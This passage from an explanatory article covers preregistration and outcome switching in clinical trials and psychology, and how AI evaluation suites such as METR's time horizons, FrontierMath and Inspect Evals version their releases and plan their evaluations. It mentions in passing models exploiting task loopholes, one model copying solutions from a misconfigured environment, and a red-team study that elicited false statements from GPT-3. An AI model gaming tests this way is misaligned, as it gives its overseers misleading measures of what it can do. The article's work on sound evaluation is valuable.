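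Another team objected that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome. By that rule, a trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years had 21 unplanned secondary outcomes. The rule makes the totals look dramatic, but researchers who can choose freely among time points can also select a flattering result.

Journals have since tried to make checking easier. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, one experiment sent registration details to peer reviewers and found no reduction in discrepancies. The feasibility study *Discrepancy review* assigned one reviewer specifically to compare the registration with the manuscript.

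### Deviations in psychology

Psychologists often register a fuller analysis plan than trial sponsors do, which gives readers more to check. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the articles that earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors could get the badge by declaring that a public plan existed, and nobody reviewed the plan itself.

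The 23 articles had 38 plans, but the team could not use 11 of them in the comparison. It could not confidently identify four, for instance because several versions existed, and seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical model. The team compared the other 27 plans with their articles on six points: the hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis.

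Two of the 27 studies followed their plan throughout. One departed from it and disclosed everything. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. Undisclosed deviations were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12), and changes to either can easily change a result. Eleven studies deviated from their planned sample size, but six of them disclosed it. In one of those six, the authors reported that they had tested 81 children instead of 80 because they had recruited one too many by mistake.

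The team then sent their assessments to the authors and changed 14 of the 162 ratings after hearing back. Some authors explained that a peer reviewer had asked for a different analysis. Others had left out details they thought too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey. The two sides still disagreed about eight ratings, mostly over whether a small difference in sample size was a deviation.

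Claesen and colleagues also recorded no deviation when a plan was vague but consistent with the article, such as when the plan mentioned "a regression" and the article reported a particular one. Researchers who plan in detail can therefore appear to deviate more often than those who don't.

These were some of the first preregistered studies in the field, and practice may have improved. Claesen and colleagues cite Heirene and colleagues' review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, 65% of which had undisclosed deviations. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, four manuscripts (28% of the sample) either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. The samples are small and the methods differ, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they do show that undisclosed deviations are not confined to one journal.

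### Are the changes harmless?

Many changes to trials are probably minor. Mott and colleagues classified 348 of the 846 changes they studied as clarifications. Of the changes with a known date, 45% came in the first year after ethical approval, when hospitals were probably starting to recruit and finding instructions that didn't make sense. In the German sample, too, more trials had minor changes than major ones.

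However, a change described as a "clarification" can still affect who is eligible. In one British trial, researchers clarified that participants must have been off a common type of antidepressant for at least two weeks. If some hospitals had read the old wording differently, this changed who could join. Another 225 changes went into a general category, in some cases because the researchers had given no more detail than "Update to Eligibility Criteria".

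If researchers were switching outcomes to get better results, the new outcomes should succeed unusually often. Lancee, Lemmens and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized-controlled trials investigating antipsychotic drugs*, tested this in 48 trials. In 20 of them, the registered outcomes changed after the trial had started, and no paper mentioned it. But seven of the 14 primary outcomes that first appeared in the papers (50%) were positive, compared with 68% of all the published primary outcomes. This is evidence against widespread cherry-picking in these trials, although 14 outcomes are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

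The larger body of research gives mixed evidence of bias. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* reports a pooled estimate that between 49% and 66% of outcome discrepancies favoured statistically significant results. That range just includes an even split, but most of it is above 50%, which would suggest bias. Studies with a discrepancy were no more likely to have significant results than studies without one, but this doesn't rule out bias, because switching outcomes can make a failed trial look like any other successful trial.

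For most of the changes they counted, none of these studies could establish whether the researchers had already seen the results. Holst and colleagues found 49 trials with a major change to the registered primary outcome between the end of the trial and publication. They had no record of when each team closed its dataset, so some teams may still have been blinded when they made the change, and others may have seen the finished results.

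## How do evaluation suites fix what a release contains?

The maintainers of an AI evaluation suite need to describe each release in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and to change its version number when a change could affect the scores. Readers can then tell whether two scores come from the same test. This detail is needed because, while the people who write a trial's protocol usually run the trial themselves, maintainers write for strangers, who may use the suite years later on models that don't exist yet.

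### What a release definition has to cover

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simpler AI benchmarks, a fixed set of 198 science questions with four answer choices each. Even so, *Why benchmarking is hard*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, found that four popular software libraries put the questions to models in four different ways, though users of all four would call the result a GPQA-Diamond score. One library set the temperature to 0 by default, two set it to 0.5 and one set it to 1. Only some added a system prompt.

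A name and a list of questions are therefore not enough. A release definition needs to cover eight things.

| Part | What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Item list and file hashes | An identifier for every item and a hash of every data file | Someone corrects an answer but keeps the old file name |
| Prompts | The exact wording, including any system prompt | Two teams ask the same question with different instructions |
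| Harness version | The exact code, tools and software environment | An upgrade gives the model a better tool |
| Model settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and how to reach the model | A hosting company ignores the requested effort |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time and cost | A longer time limit raises the score |
| Scoring code and grader model | The exact code, and the grader's version and prompt | A new grader marks the same answers differently |
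| Aggregation rule | How the results for single items become one score | One team averages the attempts and another takes a vote |
| Failed runs | The number of retries, and whether remaining failures count as wrong | A server fault looks like a weak model |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the hash, so evaluators can check in seconds that they have the right data.

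Some of these parts contain many smaller choices. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, lets users limit the messages, tokens, time or cost for each item. They can also stop a task early, and choose whether an item that crashes receives a score or makes the whole run fail. Inspect automatically records the task's version in the log of each run.

Evaluators often have to reconstruct such details from incomplete documents. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) lists poor documentation of methods, including the original code, among the main obstacles to reproducing results.

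Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question on its benchmarking site. Its internal system also links each run to the exact version of the code. When Epoch introduced the system, its public code could still differ slightly from the code it had run. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording the context of a score, with tools that convert existing results into it.

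### How much the details change a score

Not every difference in evaluation settings has a measurable effect on scores. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That gap is about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied by a similar amount even when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. The news site The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range without this qualification, which makes the settings seem to matter more than the experiment could show. Developers' reported scores on this benchmark also match those from independent runs.

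The harness has a much larger effect when a model has to act than when it answers questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for models to fix. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If a new model beats an old one by ten points with a different harness, it may be no better at fixing software.

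Evaluators who want to compare models can run them all in the same simple harness. Those who want to see the most a model can do may need the product its developer built for it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Both choices are reasonable, but if a release definition permits either without requiring evaluators to say which they used, readers can't compare the scores.

The software environment needs the same care. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, the test environment was apparently set up wrongly and contained each project's full history, including later changes. The model read existing solutions from that history instead of working them out.

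Many companies host open-weight models, and Epoch AI found even larger differences between hosts. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs for each host. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with two others. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and some returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed.

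That rule alone can account for a large gap. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but half its replies never arrive, it scores 40% when evaluators count missing replies as wrong and about 80% when they leave them out. Epoch AI counted them as wrong because it wanted to measure the hosts. On its public site, it normally clears all errors before reporting a score, so those figures aren't comparable with the ones from this experiment.

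A setting can also fail without an error message. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the requested reasoning effort did not get through correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who recorded the highest level would have described the run wrongly, so it helps to record how many tokens the model used as well as the setting requested.

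How evaluators combine several attempts deserves as much attention, but is easy to leave out of a report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces OpenAI's changing method on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. For o1, OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. For o3, it used 8 attempts, and by GPT-5 it seems to have stopped taking the most common answer and added tools.

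If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and spreads its errors over many different wrong answers, it scores 40% on that problem when single attempts are averaged. If it is instead scored on the most common answer among 64 attempts, it will almost always be right. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing results with and without tools, but it published many other results without giving the number of attempts or describing how it ran the test.

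### Rounds, version numbers and dated releases

MLCommons, an industry consortium, avoids many of these differences by running its MLPerf benchmarks in rounds. The benchmarks measure how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. For each round, MLCommons fixes the rules and a submission date, so all entrants work to the same definition. Entrants in the closed division must also use the prescribed model, while those in the open division have more freedom.

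Rounds suit companies that prepare for a common deadline. They work less well for testing new AI models, because developers release models throughout the year and want scores on the day of release. MLCommons instead numbers the releases of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests chatbots with prompts designed to draw unsafe answers, so an AILuminate grade needs to be reported with its version number.

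Inspect Evals, a shared collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, versions each task separately. Its *Task Versioning* prescribes a number and a letter, such as 3-C. Maintainers raise the number when a change could make scores non-comparable, such as a change to the data, prompts or scoring, or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter when a change could break the commands people use to run the task. A new evaluation starts at 1-A, and each new version needs an entry in a public changelog.

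Readers most often want to know whether two scores are comparable, and this system lets them check. Scores from versions 3-C and 3-D of a task are still comparable, but scores from 3-C and 4-C may not be. The maintainers don't have to prove that a change affected the scores before raising the number, which is sensible because proving it could require an expensive rerun.

This caution sometimes produces false alarms, because tasks in the same evaluation share a changelog and get new versions together. FORTRESS, for example, has one task with adversarial requests and one with harmless requests. If the maintainers fix only the adversarial task, the harmless one gets a new version number too.

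The version of the whole software package is a poorer guide to comparability than the task version. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes fixes to an evaluation or its scorer as a "patch", the smallest of three kinds of update. Users tend to install patches without much thought, but these patches can change how the software marks answers, so a paper should give the task version as well as the package version.

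Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the example of MLE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, dated 19 February 2026, skipped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each item to six minutes. A researcher who tested GPT-4o before the upgrade and GPT-5 after it might mistake the effect of the extra time for an improvement in the model.

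The guide uses illustrative scores to show two ways of making the comparison fair.

| Model | Comparability version 3 | Comparability version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o on version 3 with GPT-5 on version 4 gives a gap of 4.6 points. The gap falls to 3.5 points if the researcher reruns GPT-4o on version 4, and to 3.1 if the researcher instead runs GPT-5 on version 3. The standard errors in the example range from about 4 to 7 points, so none of these gaps is large enough to establish that GPT-5 is better.

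Rerunning the older model gives both models a score on the improved test, but it costs money and is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Running the new model on the old version of the test avoids the need to rerun the older one, but it keeps any faults that the maintainers have since fixed.

According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations, and contributors instead add already implemented evaluations to a register. Readers of results from a registered evaluation may therefore need to check how its own developers handle versions.

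EleutherAI, a research group, also gives version numbers to the tasks in its widely used harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that each task has a default configuration, but users can change any part of it. This flexibility is useful for research, but it means that a task's version number identifies only the default test, so evaluators still have to report what they changed.

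New releases of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, add newer problems, so evaluators can test a model on those that appeared after its training data ended. This makes it harder for a model to score well by reproducing solutions it was trained on. But the score then depends on the period as well as the model. If the latest problems are harder, a better model can score lower than its predecessor did on an earlier release.

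### How METR changed its tasks and its calculations

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is estimated to have a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the harness (METR, 2026).

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, leaving 228. It also updated the description, the human time estimate or both for 53 of the original tasks, which left 102 unchanged, less than half of the new suite. Reasons for removing or changing a task included confusing instructions, scoring errors and loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

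The main benefit of the new suite was to narrow the very wide uncertainty for the strongest models, because it had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the time for the others. In the old suite, it had timed people on six of the 14.

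METR reran 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some very old ones would have needed major changes to the harness. METR also skipped models that had been far from the best when they came out. It published the old and new estimates side by side, including the skipped models.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
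|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR changed its tasks and its harness at the same time, which would normally make it hard to tell which change moved the score. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new harnesses. For o3, the new harness lowered the estimate from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks then raised it to 121. The two effects partly cancelled out, so the overall increase was modest.

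Even this separation is uncertain. When METR ran o3 on the new tasks with both harnesses, the estimates were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes. But two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, had significantly higher task scores with the old harness. METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the changes and most came from the new tasks and random variation.

The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of AI progress. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. Estimates for old models went down and those for recent models went up, which made the trend steeper. The two trends also cover slightly different sets of models.

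METR's explanation for the shorter doubling time is that the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considered the new suite better and accepted a small change in what the test measures. It published both trends, which made clear that the shorter doubling time came from a revised test. A reader who saw only the new figure could easily have concluded that progress had just accelerated.

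A second revision followed on 3 March 2026, and this time the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the software that turns passes and failures into a time horizon. METR's model for the chance that an AI system completes a task can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and β to fit the results as closely as possible.

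The software also mistakenly subtracted a penalty of β² from its measure of fit. This favoured small slopes and made every curve too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerated their time horizons. Correcting the error cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones.

The error had the opposite effect on the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete four times out of five. This horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so it is a quarter of h when the slope is 1 but only a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. The flattened curves therefore tended to make models look less reliable on easier tasks, even when they overstated the 50% horizon.

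METR could correct the estimates from stored results, without rerunning any models. The suite kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, so the same model can have two different horizons under one version name. Under the rule at Inspect Evals, a bug fix that affects results requires a new comparability number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead provides a dated list of updates. It shows that METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days before the correction, so anyone quoting that model's time horizon should say when they looked it up.

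Even when the tasks are fixed, an evaluator can still choose how to calculate the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, which fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The difference seems to come from strong scores on a few public research tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Both calculations are reasonable, so an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the results could make the model look much more or less capable.

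The model used to combine results can give a lower score for better performance. In an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, because the extra successes made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Fixing the aggregation rule in advance prevents people from picking a convenient answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer makes sense.

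### How Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath

Epoch AI had to correct test items in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, it posted a warning on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after people had checked them. The work took a month, and because of the warning, readers could treat the published scores with caution during that time.

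Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of problems. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, and its changes differed somewhat from those in the other tiers.

| Set | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

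Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others. Removing a problem usually preserves less of the test's original aim than correcting it, because removal changes which skills the test covers.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose across the board. This would be expected if correct answers to some of the old problems had been marked wrong. If that were true of all the flawed problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on v1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected tables with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

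Readers can therefore still learn something from how models rank on v1, but they shouldn't put v1 and v2 scores on the same trend line, because an increase from one to the other would reflect both better models and a better answer key. Epoch AI kept v1 available, so people can check what an older claim referred to.

Models can also be compared without rerunning them all, by using only the items that a revision left unchanged. Epoch AI left 203 problems unchanged, so anyone with the individual results could compare models on those, provided the prompt and harness also stayed the same. METR's 102 unchanged tasks could be used similarly. The comparison would be noisier because it would have fewer items, but it wouldn't mix scores from two answer keys.

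The changelog for v2 gives the number of corrections and removals in each group. It doesn't identify the problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. It also doesn't list which models Epoch AI reran, so a reader has to look for this with the scores.

Other parts of the definition are unusually precise. Epoch AI publishes the full prompt and the version of each mathematics library that the model can use. A model has at most 1,000,000 tokens per problem, including what it reads and writes. Once it has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

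The hardware is specified less precisely. Each calculation may run for up to 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware" of 2025, so one that takes 29 seconds on one machine could time out on a slightly slower one. This probably affects few results, but a hash of the problem files would not show it.

Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public, and Epoch AI's scores normally cover only the private ones. A Tier 4 score therefore usually covers 41 problems, each worth about 2.4 percentage points.

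### What a fixed test leaves open

In MLPerf, companies follow the rules of the round but choose which of its benchmarks to enter. A developer could likewise run an AI benchmark correctly on ten models and publish results for only the best seven.

METR still has many decisions to make after a suite is ready. Its staff first try each new model on a small set of development tasks, then choose and adjust a suitable harness before moving to the larger test set. This is a sensible way to draw out a model's abilities, and using separate tasks reduces the risk of tuning the harness to the test. But two models can be tested on the same tasks with different harnesses, and the suite's version number doesn't identify which harness was used.

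The number of attempts is also a separate decision. In March 2026, METR said it typically ran eight attempts per task, while it gives six in its general account of how it runs an evaluation. The team often has to restart runs because the infrastructure or a task breaks. It also looks for runs in which a model exploited a loophole, and several people review these before settling the score.

METR also doesn't promise to test every important model. It has limited staff and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a published time horizon when METR last updated its list. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and the team can stand behind the result. Without a plan for each evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether a missing model was never tested, is still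 under review or produced a result that METR considered unreliable.

On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite's current tasks. The warning helps readers judge how far to trust the test, but it doesn't commit METR to running a particular model or publishing by a certain date.

A release definition makes some cuts easy to spot. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. Anyone who knows the benchmark's full size can see that 23 problems are missing and work out how much the omission could affect a score. A model that solved 334 problems would score 70.0% out of 477, but 66.8% out of 500 if the missing problems counted as failures.

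The same reasoning applies to only part of the invented safety benchmark example described earlier. If the benchmark's release definition listed all 600 prompts, a reader could see that the evaluators ran 120 too few. But the reader would need the evaluators' own dated plan to find the cuts to models and repetitions, unless the benchmark's makers had prescribed the number of each for everyone.

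## What does a pre-registration of an AI evaluation contain?

A pre-registration of an AI evaluation lists the models, prompts, settings, scoring rules and analyses that the evaluators intend to use, and their plans for handling foreseeable problems. There is no standard form, but two recent proposals are detailed enough to follow. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers an evaluation project from its first goals to its final report. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Michelle Vaccaro of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides a template for experiments on how AI agents behave.

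### Earlier attempts in machine learning

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Their organisers used the term to mean a registered report, which has to pass peer review before the experiments begin. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out that this is hard to arrange because it requires finding qualified reviewers, whereas a plain pre-registration needs only a third party to time-stamp a document. In late 2023, they believed that researchers still didn't commonly declare their modelling plans in advance. In 2026, Vaccaro was still urging conferences to consider separate tracks for preregistered studies.

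Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter procedure for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a model to forecast an outcome. Researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train candidate models on the first, choose between them on the second, and test the chosen model once on the third. This protects against a model that fits only the data it was trained on, but researchers can still choose a question that makes the model look good. In one example, a model predicts with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media message will be re-posted at least ten times, mainly because few messages are. When the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation.

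The procedure therefore uses two forms. On the first, completed before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measures of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. On the second, completed after choosing a model but before testing it, they record the model's final settings, whether anyone has already seen the test data, and anything that has changed since the first form.

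Six doctoral students tried the forms in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression among teenagers. One had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean. The student later decided that the most common answer would work better, but kept to the mean because of the form. Another had forgotten to specify how to average scores across categories and disclosed the choice on the second form.

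The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described using the test data again, which can make the final score too optimistic. The forms prompted some better decisions, but not every student learned why researchers should use the test data only once. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the forms improved anyone's results.

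AI evaluators usually test a model that someone else trained, so they have no training stage to register. But they do adjust prompts and harnesses on practice items. They could file the equivalent of the second form once they have finished these adjustments, before running the model on any real test items.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues based the structure of their protocol on CRISP-DM, a widely used late-1990s guide to data-mining projects. Evaluators work through six phases and register twice.

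| Phase | What evaluators do | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the system under test and the criteria for success; list resources and risks | |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, choose one and specify the analysis | |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and collect comments from the team | Step 3.2: deposit the plan, covering phases 1 to 3 |
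| 4. Data collection | Set up and pilot the test, run it in full, and clean the data | |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analyses and measure the uncertainty | |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, review the process and decide what to do next | Step 6.4: add the final report and explain any deviations |

In phase 1, evaluators state the purpose of the project separately from what they will measure. In a worked case on face recognition, the purpose is to find out whether a new technique is better than the old one, worse, or no different. As technical objectives, the evaluators then list the measures (such as sensitivity and specificity), the groups of people to compare, and conditions such as lighting. Readers can check whether these measurements would serve the stated purpose. Evaluators also write a contingency plan for each risk, including losing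 funding partway through.

In phase 2, evaluators have to justify their method on better grounds than popularity. According to Carro and colleagues, popularity is the main reason leading developers give for their choice of benchmarks.

Phase 5 needs the most care because evaluators can change the analysis after seeing results. They begin by exploring the data, and may then revise the analysis plan or the rules for excluding items, as long as they document the reasons. It can be hard to tell a sensible revision from one that favours the result they wanted, so evaluators can report the registered analysis alongside the revised one, as *IatroBench* does.

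Evaluators can keep the first registration private, or share it only with a trusted third party or a review board. They can also remove sensitive details before depositing it. These options make the protocol usable for tests with dangerous content, but outsiders can't compare the plan with the report until the evaluators release the plan.

Public registration also makes it harder for evaluators to cheat by finishing a study, then writing a plan and registering it as if they hadn't started. This is risky if reviewers can require changes to the plan, because a reviewer might ask for a different prompt, and the finished runs would no longer match the plan.

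PREP-Eval doesn't yet have its own registry. Evaluators choose a time-stamped repository or a version control system, which stores the successive versions of a file. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive and manage the registrations.

### A worked case

Carro and colleagues apply all six phases to a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues, who searched for prompts that make GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produce false statements. People labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, then used it to train another model to write prompts. On average, 74% of the completions from that model's prompts were false, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts.

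The objective in the PREP-Eval version of the plan is to raise the share of false completions from 30% to above 70%, using a reasonably diverse set of prompts. Carro and colleagues wrote this version after the results were public, and nobody had registered the study beforehand, so readers can't treat the 70% target as a prediction that came true.

With 100 prompts, the result also has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate could be below 70%, though it is clearly far above 30%. Carro and colleagues note that the original study did not report a margin of error.

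The diversity of the prompts is a bigger problem. They dealt mainly with US politics and Russia, and the researchers had no way to measure whether they were diverse enough. If the researchers had tried to register a criterion for diversity, they would probably have noticed this before paying people to label 20,000 statements. Carro and colleagues found a similar gap in a study of fairness in negotiations between AI agents, where high accuracy counted as success but nobody had defined "high".

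### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's template is for experiments in which AI models replace human participants, for example in economic games or negotiations. Most of its fields would work just as well for a benchmark.

| Field | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4"; for an open-weight model, a hash of the file and any compression |
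| Access | The version of the provider's interface and the date of use |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings and random seeds |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction and example |
| Retrieved material | The documents a model can draw on and how the software selects them |
| Pilot history | The number of prompt versions tried, the models tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
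| Main analyses | The outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Excluded answers | What happens to refused, malformed or filtered answers |
| Grader model | Its version and prompt, and what happens if graders disagree or refuse |
| Variants | Every model, prompt and range of settings in a robustness check |
| Sharing | Whether and where the researchers will publish raw outputs, data and code |
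| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

Researchers need to record a model's exact version and the date because the provider can change the model's behaviour without changing its name. They copy prompts into the pre-registration word for word because small changes in wording or formatting can alter the answers.

The rule for malformed answers can matter as much as the one for refusals. Suppose researchers ask a model for a number and it replies "about 40". One scoring program might record 40, while another might reject the answer. If one model hedges like this more often than the others, the choice of program changes how the models compare.

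The pilot history shows how much the team tried before registering its plan. A team that tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have been fixing unclear wording, or it may have kept the prompt that gave the expected result. If there were no real effect, fifteen independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. A reader who sees only the registered prompt can't account for the earlier attempts.

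Because PREP-Eval places pilots after registration, readers can see everything the pilot changed, but the first plan is likely to need more amendments. With Vaccaro's approach, the registered plan should be more stable, but readers have to trust the researchers' account of what they tried beforehand.

The strictest part of the template covers robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds for other models or prompts. Researchers list every variant in advance and report all the results, including those that contradict the main finding. As Vaccaro points out, the evidence is much stronger when researchers commit to testing three models and report all three than when they try six and report the three that worked. The resulting papers could contain identical tables, so readers need the registration to tell them apart.

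The same rule helps answer the objection that any single choice of model and prompt is arbitrary. Researchers can register a set of models, prompts and settings, and the method for combining the results, such as reporting the average, or the worst result if safety is the main concern. The finding then applies to a defined range of conditions, though not to models or prompts outside it.

### Changing a study by a rule written beforehand

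Researchers sometimes need early results to finish designing a study. Vaccaro allows for this with a staged plan, in which researchers register the first stage and the rules for moving to the next. For example, they will give the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

Researchers who follow such a rule have not amended the protocol or deviated from it, because the change was part of the protocol from the start. Readers can check whether the researchers followed the rule by comparing the pilot's accuracy with the version of the test they then used. A plan to "adjust the difficulty as needed" would permit the same change, but readers could not tell whether the researchers had made it for the right reason.

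A staged rule can still make results harder to compare. If strong models get the harder items and weak models don't, their scores come from different tests. Evaluators who want to rank models should therefore set the difficulty once, based on the combined pilot results for all the models, and give every model the same items.

A rule for changing the plan is safest when it is based on something unrelated to the scores, such as a spending limit or a developer's withdrawal of a model. Either can force a change without giving evaluators a reason to favour a particular result.

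### A registration for the invented benchmark

The evaluators who ran out of money partway through the invented safety benchmark could have registered the following plan before they started. A real registration would include the full list of models and the grader's full instructions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does each of eight models give an unsafe answer, and which models differ? |
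| Models | Eight exact versions, with providers and planned dates of use |
| Test items | All 600 prompts in release 1.0, with the hash of the file; one random shuffle, with a published seed |
| Repetitions | Five per prompt |
| Settings and budgets | No system prompt; temperature 1; at most 2,000 tokens per answer; up to three retries after a server error |
| Scoring | Grader model A labels each answer safe or unsafe; two people label any answer it refuses to grade |
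| Refusals and failures | A refusal counts as safe; an answer still empty after three retries counts as missing; the report gives both numbers for each model |
| Main outcome | Share of unsafe answers, averaged within each prompt and then across prompts, with a 95% interval |
| Second outcome | Share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in the first three repetitions |
| Comparisons | All 28 pairs of models, with a correction for multiple tests |
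| Pilot history | Four versions of the grader's instructions, tried on two models with 50 practice prompts outside the 600 |
| Staged rule | Before the main run, people label 200 practice answers; if grader A disagrees with more than 10% of their labels, grader B replaces it throughout |
| Order of the run | Repetitions 1 to 3 first, in shuffled order, with all eight models finishing a prompt before the next begins; then repetitions 4 and 5 |
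| If money runs out | Stop at $6,000 and discard any prompt that some models have not finished in repetitions 1 to 3; keep all eight models; with fewer than 300 prompts, publish the rates but no ranking |
| If a developer withdraws a model | Report its completed answers separately; add no replacement |
| Access to results | Nobody sees scores from the main run until it has stopped |
| Status | Data collection has not begun |

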